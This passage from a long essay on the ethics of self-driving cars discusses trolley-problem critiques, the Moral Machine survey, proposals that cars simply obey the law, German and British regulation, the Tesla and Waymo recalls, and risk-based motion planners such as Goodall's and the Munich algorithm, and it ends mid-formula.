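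Awad and colleagues partly agree, since they say public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. They want to know what people will tolerate, and their survey provides some evidence. For example, a German ethics commission said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age. The survey suggests that a government following this advice should prepare to explain itself if a car ever spares adults and kills a child.

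Harris's objection has more force against a voting-based system, proposed by some of the same researchers, that would use the answers to make a car's decisions automatically. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that this moves from what people prefer to what a machine ought to do, a step the data alone cannot justify. He mainly criticizes the use of dilemmas as benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a way of scoring performance on them. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a benchmark for image-recognition programs. If researchers test a driving algorithm against the Moral Machine, its score measures how closely it matches the average visitor, but they may report the score as a measure of how ethical the algorithm is.

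LaCroix thinks this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time to see when people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. He thinks they can conclude at most that if someone has certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. Dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so they can't be used to check whether a choice is correct.

The claim that crash dilemmas distract from the real ethical choices goes a little too far. Some of the Moral Machine's cases are hardly dilemmas, and if a car would kill a person to save a cat, its makers should want to know. But a high score would prove very little, because the algorithm is given exact information about who is in the road. The software in Uber's test car never recognised the woman the car killed in Tempe as a pedestrian, and a car with the same fault could still match the public's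 answers perfectly.

LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so social acceptability is the best available measure. He answers that researchers should then say they measured acceptability. This matters commercially because a company whose car scored well on an established test could advertise it as ethical, and buyers might not realise that the test only compared the car's choices with those of visitors to a website.

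### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich agrees that people rely too much on trolley cases, but he does not think their rarity is a good reason to object to them. He raises four other objections.

His first point is that a trolley case requires both an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to choose whom it harms, and these may not occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If they work and the car is moving slowly enough to choose, hitting a wall may only injure its passenger while hitting a pedestrian may kill the pedestrian, so the harms are unequal. At a speed high enough for the wall to kill the passenger, the car may not have time to steer.

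This works better for choices between a passenger and a pedestrian than for choices between pedestrians. Suppose two people step out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and a third is standing to one side. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the two at about 26 km/h. If it instead uses all its tyres' grip to steer, and steers instantly, it can move about 1.8 metres sideways and miss them, but it hits the third person at close to 50 km/h. So a car can have a choice of victims when a collision is unavoidable. But Himmelreich is right that the choice is not as simple as in the thought experiment. Whether it is worse to hit two people at 26 km/h or one at 50 km/h depends on both the number of people and how badly each would be injured.

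Himmelreich's second objection is that trolley cases suit cars that follow explicit rules, but many engineers now train neural networks instead. The political scientist Heather Roff similarly complains in *The folly of trolleys*, published by Brookings, that talk of trolleys keeps people from understanding how the cars work.

He also objects that trolley cases are about what one person should do, although the real question is what rule a society should adopt when its members disagree. That question is political, and the answer may have to be a compromise that few people would have chosen on their own.

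Himmelreich doubts that an agreed solution to one trolley case would help much with other decisions, because a small change, such as the age of one pedestrian, might change the right answer. The legal scholar Barbara Fried has argued that none of the principles drawn from decades of work on trolley problems can deal with everyday risk. People's intuitions may also be unreliable in situations so unlike any they have experienced.

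Himmelreich still sees some use for trolley cases. They are good for teaching, and they have shown that many people approve of a car that would sacrifice its passengers for the greater good but would not want to ride in one. A manufacturer might therefore struggle to sell the car that most people consider right.

### Crosswalks and left turns

Himmelreich wants people to discuss much more common situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view of it, turning left across oncoming traffic, or driving through a busy intersection. A human driver approaching a crosswalk slows down without thinking about exactly how much. An engineer has to specify how much the car slows down or train it to do so, and her decision affects every crosswalk her company's cars approach.

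The engineer could make the car copy human drivers, but research suggests that they treat pedestrians differently according to race, age and income. A car trained on their behaviour might learn to do the same. Pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will always stop may also step out whenever they like, and the engineer has to decide how far to discourage this.

A difference of 2 mph can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. In the crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and had slowed to 6 mph when it hit the child, according to *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, an article in the urban-planning newsletter College Towns. The article claims that the limit there was 15 mph when children were present. A car that brakes steadily from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so with the same braking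 over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation is simplified, since the child was also moving and brakes take time to act.

A driver turning across traffic faces a similar choice about how large a gap to wait for. James O'Malley (2026), in his newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, describes a collision in London that June between an oncoming motorbike and a Waymo that was leaving a queue of traffic to turn into a side street. Whatever caused that crash, a car that waits for a larger gap gives oncoming riders more room but holds up the people behind it.

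Himmelreich also finds ethical questions in competition and law. If one company discovers a safer way to approach crosswalks, regulators have to decide whether it may keep the method to itself. Making companies share it could save lives, but would weaken their reason to pay for research.

American courts partly base compensation for a death on the income the victim's family has lost. Suppose that slowing down more at crosswalks prevents one death per 200 million crossings and costs a company 1 cent per crossing in lost time. If a death costs the company $4 million in a rich district and $1 million in a poor one, slowing down saves it 2 cents per crossing in the rich district and half a cent in the poor one. The company would make more money by slowing down more only in the rich district. This could happen even if nobody at the company disliked poor people, and studying trolley cases would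 not reveal it.

Many complaints about today's robotaxis concern ordinary situations. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Luiza Hatlestad (2026) mentions cars that blocked ambulances and bike lanes, drove into closed construction zones and illegally passed stopped school buses. Some of these are faults that nobody would defend. Where a car should let out a passenger is more of an ethical question, because stopping in the most convenient place for her may force a cyclist into traffic.

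### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases against four arguments, drawing mainly on Himmelreich for the critics' side. The first is that they won't happen. Keeling thinks some might, but he is willing to assume that none will, because he denies that this would make them irrelevant. He compares them with the ideal gas law,

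PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts the behaviour of many real gases fairly well. Trolley cases similarly leave out complications so that philosophers can see which features of an action matter morally.

Keeling uses dilemmas to argue against the idea that a car only has to avoid harm. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, a surgeon should kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people think this would be wrong, although they would allow a trolley driver to steer towards one person instead of five. In another of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into him and killing him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead,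 which suggests that there is a moral difference between killing people and letting them die.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that only total harm matters. It is less effective against the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, whom Keeling quotes, because they called avoiding harm the *main* safety goal, not the only one. The comparison with gases is also too favourable to trolley cases. Physicists can measure a real gas to see how far the law is wrong, but nobody can check in the same way whether a principle drawn from trolley cases holds in traffic.

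The second argument is that real collisions are morally different, chiefly because they involve risk. Keeling replies that a standard way to choose under risk, which resembles Goodall's formula for expected harm, weights the moral value of each possible result by its probability and recommends the action with the highest total. Using it requires first deciding how good or bad the results are, and he thinks trolley cases help with that. Suppose braking creates a 30% chance that the motorcyclist's skid will kill five people, while accelerating is certain to kill the motorcyclist and save the five. Braking leads to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 expected deaths and accelerating to 1, so a car that counted only deaths would accelerate. But if killing is twice as bad as letting someone die, accelerating scores −2 and braking −1.5, so the car should brake.

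Keeling is right that a distinction drawn from trolley cases can matter under risk. But everyone in a trolley case either dies or is safe, so such cases reveal little about how to distribute risk. Exposing one cyclist to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death leads to the same expected number of deaths as exposing 1,000 cyclists to a 1-in-a-million chance each. Someone may still think the first is less fair, and no trolley case would show whether she is right. Himmelreich has the stronger argument on this point about ordinary driving, because most of its ethical questions are about distributing risk.

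Keeling concedes most on the third argument, that cars cannot reason the way trolley cases suppose. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take in a dilemma and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, has the car choose the action that gives the person in most danger the best chance of survival. Keeling accepts that such algorithms assume knowledge a car will not have and do not fit the way engineers build cars. He calls this objection decisive against using trolley cases as inputs to an algorithm, but thinks the cases can still help people work out what makes an action right and discuss it with engineers.

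His example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, it may be permissible to kill one person if the same event saves more people, as when a bystander diverts a trolley, but not if that person's death is merely a means to saving them, as when someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A design team that accepted this principle would have a reason not to let a car use a person as a barrier. This is a legitimate use of trolley cases, though most of the team's decisions will be about things like speed at crosswalks, where Kamm's principle gives little guidance.

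The last argument is that a car's values are a political question. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept them, but says that acceptance is not enough, because if most people wanted cars to follow an immoral rule, there would be a moral reason to refuse. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. Keeling's point is sound, and it helps explain why a car should not favour executives even if the public does. Himmelreich is more convincing about procedure, because a philosopher with a good argument still has no authority to decide for everyone else, while a legislature can consider the argument and vote.

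### Where the choices lie

The unavoidability argument assumes only that driving puts people at risk and that different manoeuvres divide the risk differently. It does not require a crash in which someone has to die, so showing that trolley cases are rare or artificial does not refute it, though it does refute the view that such cases are the only reason to consider a vehicle's ethics. Goodall himself warned in 2016 that critics could dismiss the whole subject by attacking the trolley problem.

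Most of the philosophical critics accept that there are ethical choices to make. Himmelreich writes in an article for the World Economic Forum (2018) that ethical quandaries are everywhere, such as when a city must choose between spending money on diabetes prevention and on more social workers. Roff expects self-driving cars to raise new ethical questions that bear very little resemblance to trolley problems. Such critics mostly agree with Goodall, except about how much attention a dramatic example deserves.

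People who expect careful cars to avoid dilemmas are closer to this position than they may think. Stanford CIS (2015), a law school centre, recommends that self-driving vehicles drive carefully enough to avoid dilemmas or reduce the harm when they occur. This is sensible, but driving more carefully usually takes longer, and someone has to decide how much delay to accept. In the same article, the centre asks how safe is safe enough, which is partly an ethical question.

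It is harder to tell whether dilemmas have distracted people from such decisions. Many of the 2.3 million people who used the Moral Machine might otherwise never have thought about the ethics of cars. A similar website could ask how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, though fewer people would probably share it.

Hatlestad reports that Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. The tunnel dilemma could not arise on the passengerless miles, because an empty car should obviously hit a wall if doing so avoids a child. But an empty car still adds some danger for the people it passes, and the company has to decide whether the trip is worth that danger.

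## Is it enough for the vehicle to obey the law?

People have argued for more than a century about how to share the risks of the road, and they have written many of their conclusions into law. Speed limits and rights of way, for example, protect some people by slowing others down. Someone can accept that driving involves many ethical choices and still think that engineers have none to make, because legislatures and courts have already made them. This objection is the seventh of the nine criticisms that Goodall answered. It often goes with another of the nine, that automated vehicles will hardly ever be responsible for a crash, since a car that always obeys the law should rarely be at fault.

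### Society decides, then the owner

*Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), by a sociologist and a computer scientist, divides a driver's ethical choices into two groups. Society makes some collectively, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, and enforces them with fines and prison. A car has to comply with these rules but doesn't need to deliberate about them, just as individual drivers don't get to decide whether drunk driving is wrong. The law leaves other choices to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker or pay more for cleaner fuel. The Etzionis think a car should make those choices as its owner would.

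Owners could choose from a menu of settings, and Tesla already let them set the distance to the car in front. But most people never change a default, so the Etzionis propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers the owner's moral preferences from her past behavior. If she buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental charity, the bot would have her car switch off its engine at stops. They compare it to the Nest thermostat, which spends a week learning how warm people like their home and then saves energy when they are out. In rare emergencies that neither the law nor the bot covers, they would let the car choose at random whom to harm, and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims.

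This is a good argument against putting moral theories into cars. A car can stop at every stop sign without a moral theory that explains why it should. The Etzionis also leave the most important decisions to legislatures, which have more authority to make them than philosophers or engineers do. They argue that the car doesn't need to make these decisions, but they don't deny that the decisions are ethical.

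The weak point is their assumption that whatever the law leaves open does no significant harm. When they consider an owner with bad preferences, they rely on it to answer that society has already prohibited the choices that matter. Yet one of their own examples is how much room a car gives pedestrians beyond the legal minimum. A careless owner would get a bot that passes people closely, and the pedestrians would bear the risk. Laws often leave such things open because the police could not enforce a rule in centimetres, or because human drivers could not follow one.

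Their plan also assumes that the car has a private owner. Waymo runs its own fleet of taxis, so leaving a decision to the owner means leaving it to the company that wrote the software.

Choosing at random is not neutral either. If a car must hit either one person or five, a random choice kills three people on average, while always hitting the one kills one. Someone may still prefer the random choice because it gives everybody an equal chance of surviving, but an engineer who programs it has valued equal chances over saving more lives.

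### What drivers owe each other

Engineers at Ford worked out a more detailed proposal with Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford. Gerdes explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that Ford has a policy of always following the law. The group wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated vehicles, and whether such a vehicle could ever be right to break a traffic law.

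In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) answer that the traffic code is only one part of the law. Courts have also held that drivers owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road, and that breaking a traffic rule can be defensible if necessary to prevent a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

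From this body of law they derive four principles:

1. The car maintains its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It breaks a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and obeying the rule would do more harm.
3. Otherwise it obeys every explicit rule, including speed limits that most people ignore.
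4. If a rule calls for judgement, the car may interpret it in a way that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

To put these principles into a motion planner, D'Amato and colleagues surround the car with three nested zones. If other road users stay outside the largest, the car can respond to them without braking or steering uncomfortably. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. The innermost fits closely around the car, with a small allowance for sensor error, and anyone about to enter it is about to be hit. The planner may not choose a path predicted to bring someone into the middle zone. If someone enters that zone anyway, the car may come closer to that person than the duty of care normally allows, but not to anyone else.

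Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, misses her and returns. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will hit her. Its response doesn't depend on how many people are in each place or how badly they would be hurt.

Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from an automated vehicle. He also doubts that anyone can predict the injuries from a swerve well enough to weigh one person's against another's. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion by moral argument. He thinks a car should not swerve around someone in its path if doing so would endanger others, even if diverting the trolley in the thought experiment would be right.

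The proposal is predictable and does not require a car to know things it cannot know, but it can be harsh. Suppose the duty of care to an oncoming car requires a gap of 1 metre, and a swerve would save the pedestrian but leave only 60 centimetres. The swerve would hit nobody, but the planner has to reject it and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious zone could rule out evasive action that would have worked. They want the zone to be no larger than the duty of care requires, but the law seldom states that duty as a distance.

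Following distance is an example. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, asks only that it be "reasonable and prudent". To avoid hitting the car in front if it brakes suddenly, a car needs a gap of roughly

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × own braking) − speed² ÷ (2 × braking of the car in front).

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car with a reaction time of half a second needs a gap of 14 metres to avoid hitting the car in front if both brake equally hard. If the engineer assumes that the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared and her own at only 5, it needs 43 metres. A court would probably consider 14 metres too close, but it would not tell her whether to choose 35 or 43. The longer gap protects the people in front, but other drivers will keep cutting into it and the road will carry fewer cars.

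Gerdes says that a car whose rules never mention dilemmas would still respond in some way when it faced one, whether someone designed that response or it emerged from the rules. He therefore accepts the main point of the unavoidability argument. His group took its answer from the law, but it had to choose how to interpret the law. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that the necessity defence gives some support to acting for the greater good, but they prefer a strict reading under which nobody's rights may be traded away.

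### A branch in the road

Patrick Lin imagines a tree branch lying in the road beside a double yellow line. If nothing is coming, a sensible driver crosses the line and goes around it. Goodall says a car programmed to obey the law would have to wait until somebody cleared the branch. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay first published in *The Atlantic*, the car's unexpected stop also causes a crash with the drivers behind it.

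The example is a sound objection to a car programmed with only the traffic code, but the law as a whole handles such cases better. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that a driver commits no offence by leaving her lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has left the bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues think developers can safely extend the ruling to pedestrians and other fallen objects. But it applies only in Texas, and it concerned the duty to stay in a lane, so it may not cover crossing a double yellow line. Few traffic offences reach an appeals court, so developers will often find no relevant ruling.

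Some traffic codes allow drivers to cross the line to get past an obstruction when it is safe. Goodall objects that an engineer then has to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a computer that never identifies objects with complete certainty. D'Amato and colleagues would count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, but a bus at a stop or a cyclist riding slowly uphill is a less clear case.

"Safe" is even harder to interpret, because a law that allows crossing the line "when safe" doesn't specify how likely it must be that the other lane is clear. Suppose a company's cars cross as soon as they estimate a 99.9% chance that the lane is clear. If they do this 100,000 times a year and their estimates are accurate, they will meet an oncoming vehicle about 100 times. Requiring 99.999% would reduce that to about one, but the cars would wait much longer behind each van.

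Goodall concedes that legislators could solve the problem of automated vehicle ethics by writing enough laws in terms a computer could apply. They would have to choose the percentage themselves, and that would be an ethical choice.

Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, want cars to be able to break traffic rules to reduce the risk to people on the road. They use the examples of speeding and mounting the pavement to argue that current rules don't suit automated vehicles, and they think it would be inappropriate to write special rules for these vehicles. D'Amato and colleagues think a company that dislikes a rule should raise it with the regulator.

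Taking the matter to the regulator is better for ordinary driving. A company that lets its cars speed whenever its engineers think it safe takes that decision away from the public. Strict obedience also gives the public more control than it has over human drivers, because a lower speed limit would slow every automated car at once. The two proposals differ less in an emergency, since both allow a car to break a rule to prevent harm.

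### A car that is never to blame

Goodall answers the criticism about responsibility by distinguishing between being free from liability and behaving ethically. He thinks a vehicle should protect everyone, including the people who caused the crash.

American law largely supports his view. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, drivers must take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, whatever the other rules allow. Guidance for California's courts adds that a driver must swerve as well as brake, if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing illegally, but this did not remove the duty to avoid her.

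Even so, a company can escape blame for harm that it could have prevented. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent, although the driver can rebut this by showing, for example, that the vehicle in front stopped unexpectedly. Suppose that with one braking setting, a company's cars cause 2 crashes a year and other drivers run into the back of them 20 times. With a gentler setting, the cars cause 3 crashes a year and other drivers run into them 8 times. A company that cared only about avoiding fault would choose the first setting and have 22 crashes instead of 11.

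The law may also require too little of a car that could help someone at little risk to its passengers. In his paper on the duty to act, Goodall considers whether a vehicle should take such a risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. In most American states, a bystander has no general duty to rescue a stranger. If the car in Goodall's crosswalk example pulls away and the pedestrian is hit, a court might well blame only the distracted driver. Many people would still think badly of a company that programmed its cars to pull away.

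Liability law compensates victims and can help fill a responsibility gap, but deciding who pays after a crash does not settle how the car should have driven.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Germany has tried to regulate dilemmas directly. In 2017 the government's Ethics Commission, a group of fourteen experts led by a former constitutional judge, published twenty ethical rules in *Automated and Connected Driving*. The rules require vehicles to drive defensively enough to keep dilemmas from arising. If harm is unavoidable, vehicles must damage property or hit an animal rather than injure a person. They may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and the people who create a risk may not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

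The commission did not think anyone could program a choice between one human life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question, because too much depends on the situation. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, summed up this view in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, saying that the people who write the software should not choose who survives.

This rests on the German constitutional principle of human dignity, which forbids treating a person as a mere object and gives every life equal value. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that a law letting algorithms decide over life and death could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

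The commission's position on numbers is hard to follow. It forbids offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Perhaps it meant that a manufacturer may adopt a policy that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, but may not weigh particular people on the road against one another. However, the same software instruction could do both.

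Germany's parliament passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move them from testing into regular operation. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a regulation from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, sets out the details of approval and operation. A further law amended it in May 2026.

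Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever the vehicle does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

This settles some cases. The car must hit a dog rather than a child, and it may not prefer the younger of two pedestrians. But the section does not specify whether the car may steer towards one person to spare three, whether its passengers count the same as people outside, or how to choose between a 10% risk of death for one pedestrian and a 6% risk for each of two cyclists. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, call the German regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous.

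Criminal law does not settle the question either. German lawyers discuss an ancient case in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and the second pushes the first off. He acts unlawfully, but the law excuses him because it cannot demand that he sacrifice himself. A programmer's own life is not in danger, so she can hardly use the same excuse. Paulo and colleagues point out that, on a conservative reading, the law would require a car to let two people die rather than kill one of them to save the other. They consider the additional death a serious loss to accept for the sake of keeping the law blameless, and suggest that a state's duty to protect life might oblige it to choose.

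Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked 843 Americans questions like those in the Moral Machine, but added the option of treating both groups equally. 61% took that option when the choice was between young and old, but 82% still wanted the car to save more lives over fewer. The Moral Machine's researchers reply that their own visitors could adjust their answers towards equality, and that the strong preferences, including the one for the young, mostly remained. Those visitors may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices, however. If Bigman and Gray are right, the German ban on considering age is closer to public opinion than the Moral Machine suggested. But the statute leaves open whether a car should save the greater number, which most people clearly prefer.

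The statute deals better with Lin's example of the branch. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. A person then decides whether crossing the line is reasonable. There is no time for this when a child runs out a second before impact.

### "Careful and competent" drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no rule about dilemmas. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act defines both words as matters of degree. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

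The transport secretary has to use a statement of safety principles to judge what is acceptable. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver's. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

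British courts already judge careless driving by a similar standard. It works well for ruling out what no careful driver would do, but it is less useful when careful drivers differ. One competent driver will follow a cyclist for a minute, while another will overtake after ten seconds with a little less room. A vehicle could also match careful drivers overall and still be worse for cyclists.

The safety principles could address this by setting a standard for each group of road users. Reed and colleagues quote a similar recommendation from a 2020 report for the European Commission, that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm to their users or the people they encounter, compared with conventional driving. Such a rule would forbid making cyclists worse off than they are now, but if everyone became safer, the manufacturer would still have to decide how to divide the benefit.

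### Two American recalls

In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software, which requires a human driver to supervise, had a feature that let them roll through junctions with stop signs on every side. According to Tesla's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, the cars could do this at up to 5.6 mph, and only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and removed it with a software update.

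The Etzionis give stopping completely at a stop sign as an example of a choice that society has already made. Tesla's engineers chose differently and let the car roll through when it detected no one. Many human drivers do the same, and they hurt nobody if the junction really is empty, but the car could have missed someone. A full stop gives its cameras and its driver more time to notice that person, so there is a good reason for the rule even when it looks pointless. Tesla offered the rolling stop as part of an "assertive" driving style that owners could select, although the extra risk fell mainly on people outside the car. In this case the law required a full stop, and the regulator enforced it.

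Waymo's recall of December 2025 was different because the company did not intend to break the rule. Drivers in every American state generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles.

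The right action for those taxis was clear without an ethicist's help, because the rule was explicit and everyone agreed with it. But the software did not follow it reliably. A company that intends to obey the law may still need years of engineering to do so.

Waymo did face an ethical choice about what to do in the meantime. The district said that some of the violations happened after the company had updated its software to prevent them. It asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road during school bus pickup and drop-off hours until the problem was fixed, but Waymo kept them running. The traffic code required each taxi to stop for each bus, but it did not specify whether a company whose taxis sometimes failed to stop should keep running them at those hours.

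## If the vehicle makes ethical choices anyway, should they be written down?

Traffic law leaves manufacturers many decisions about risk, and their vehicles will divide risk among people even if nobody at the company thinks about it. That doesn't mean engineers should program ethical principles into the vehicle. They could write rules about lanes and speeds without mentioning people. They could agree on a written policy, such as how much danger to a cyclist is acceptable to save a minute, and adjust the software until the cars comply, without programming the policy itself into the vehicle. Or they could program an ethical formula into the motion planner, which would estimate everyone's risk as the vehicle drives and use the formula to compare paths.

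### Minimising total damage

The eighth of the nine criticisms Goodall answered is that a vehicle should try to minimise damage at all times. If that were right, engineers would need good crash models and no ethics research. But the rule is itself an ethical one, taken from utilitarianism, and it treats some people badly.

If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet, a car that minimises damage will hit the one with the helmet because he is more likely to survive. If it has to hit one of two cars and injuries are likely, it will choose the one with the better safety rating. If its designers measure damage in dollars, it may choose the cheaper car. Goodall objects that such a vehicle unfairly targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. The rule would hardly discourage anyone from wearing a helmet, though, because forced choices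 between two riders are rare and a helmet helps in every other crash.

Better sensors would make the problem worse. According to figures that Goodall cites, in a crash between two similar cars, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of about the same age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could estimate these differences from a camera image, and was programmed only to minimize expected deaths, would steer toward sober young men rather than other people.

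One remedy is to keep information such as helmet use out of the calculation. German law forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics, though it is unclear whether wearing a helmet counts as one. But few people would want to exclude everything that affects survival, because a car should take into account that a pedestrian has no car body protecting her. A car body protects its occupants much as a helmet protects its wearer, so a designer who counts one and ignores the other needs a reason. A plausible reason is that a car endangers other people and a helmet does not, but a designer who relies on it is no longer simply minimising damage.

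### Goodall's risk management

Goodall proposed in 2016 that engineers borrow from risk management, which governments and companies use for dangers such as floods and radiation. The analyst multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of one death. A car could add up these products for each manoeuvre and compare the totals.

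His example comes from a patent that Google received in 2015. In it, a self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal. The car could move into the left lane for a better view, but moving has its own risks. The patent lists these risks and gives each an invented magnitude.

| Possible event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
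| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the car is going straight and 58 if it plans to turn right, so it should move only if the better view is worth more than that. The values are only illustrations, but the penalty is 50 for interfering with the turn and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, so a car with these settings would accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid spoiling its turn. The inventors probably never meant that. Writing such numbers down can help because readers can then check them and point out problems like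 this one.

Risk management also recommends an action in every case, while a list of duties may not. In Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot gets stuck because an order conflicts with its duty to protect itself. Ranking duties strictly causes a different problem. Goodall discusses a design by Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton in which the car's priorities are to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, when it could have braked and had a gentle collision.

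Goodall admits that his proposal shares some of the faults of minimising damage. A car might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because hitting one would do more harm. Over time, more of its crashes might then be with small, cheap cars. If poorer people own most of those, the policy discriminates against them, even though its designers only wanted to improve safety.

Multiplying by probability also treats one certain death as no worse than exposing 1,000 people to a 1-in-1,000 risk each. Goodall suggests making the penalty rise faster than the probability. An engineer could replace the probability p with p × (1 + 9p). A certain death would then score 10, while the 1,000 small risks would together score about 1.01. That fits the common view that it is worse to sacrifice a particular person than to expose many people to a slight danger, but someone still has to decide how much worse,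 which the 9 sets in this formula.

### The Munich planner

Goodall described an approach and left the details to others. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) worked out a complete planner at the Technical University of Munich, designed to distribute risk fairly in all kinds of driving, not only in emergencies. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023.

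Their motion planner, like others, generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and follows the one with the best score. But it also estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, and sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid. It chooses only from the best level that contains any paths.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For person i on path u,

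R_i(u) = the highest value of p_i × H_i at any moment on the path,

where p_i is the probability that the vehicle collides with that person and H_i is the estimated harm, from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

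Δv is a person's sudden change in speed in the crash, and c₀, c₁ and c_area are constants from the crash data. c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own version of the formula because they suffer worse injuries at the same Δv. The result is the probability of at least a serious injury.

When two road users A and B collide,

Δv of A = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × speed at which they meet.

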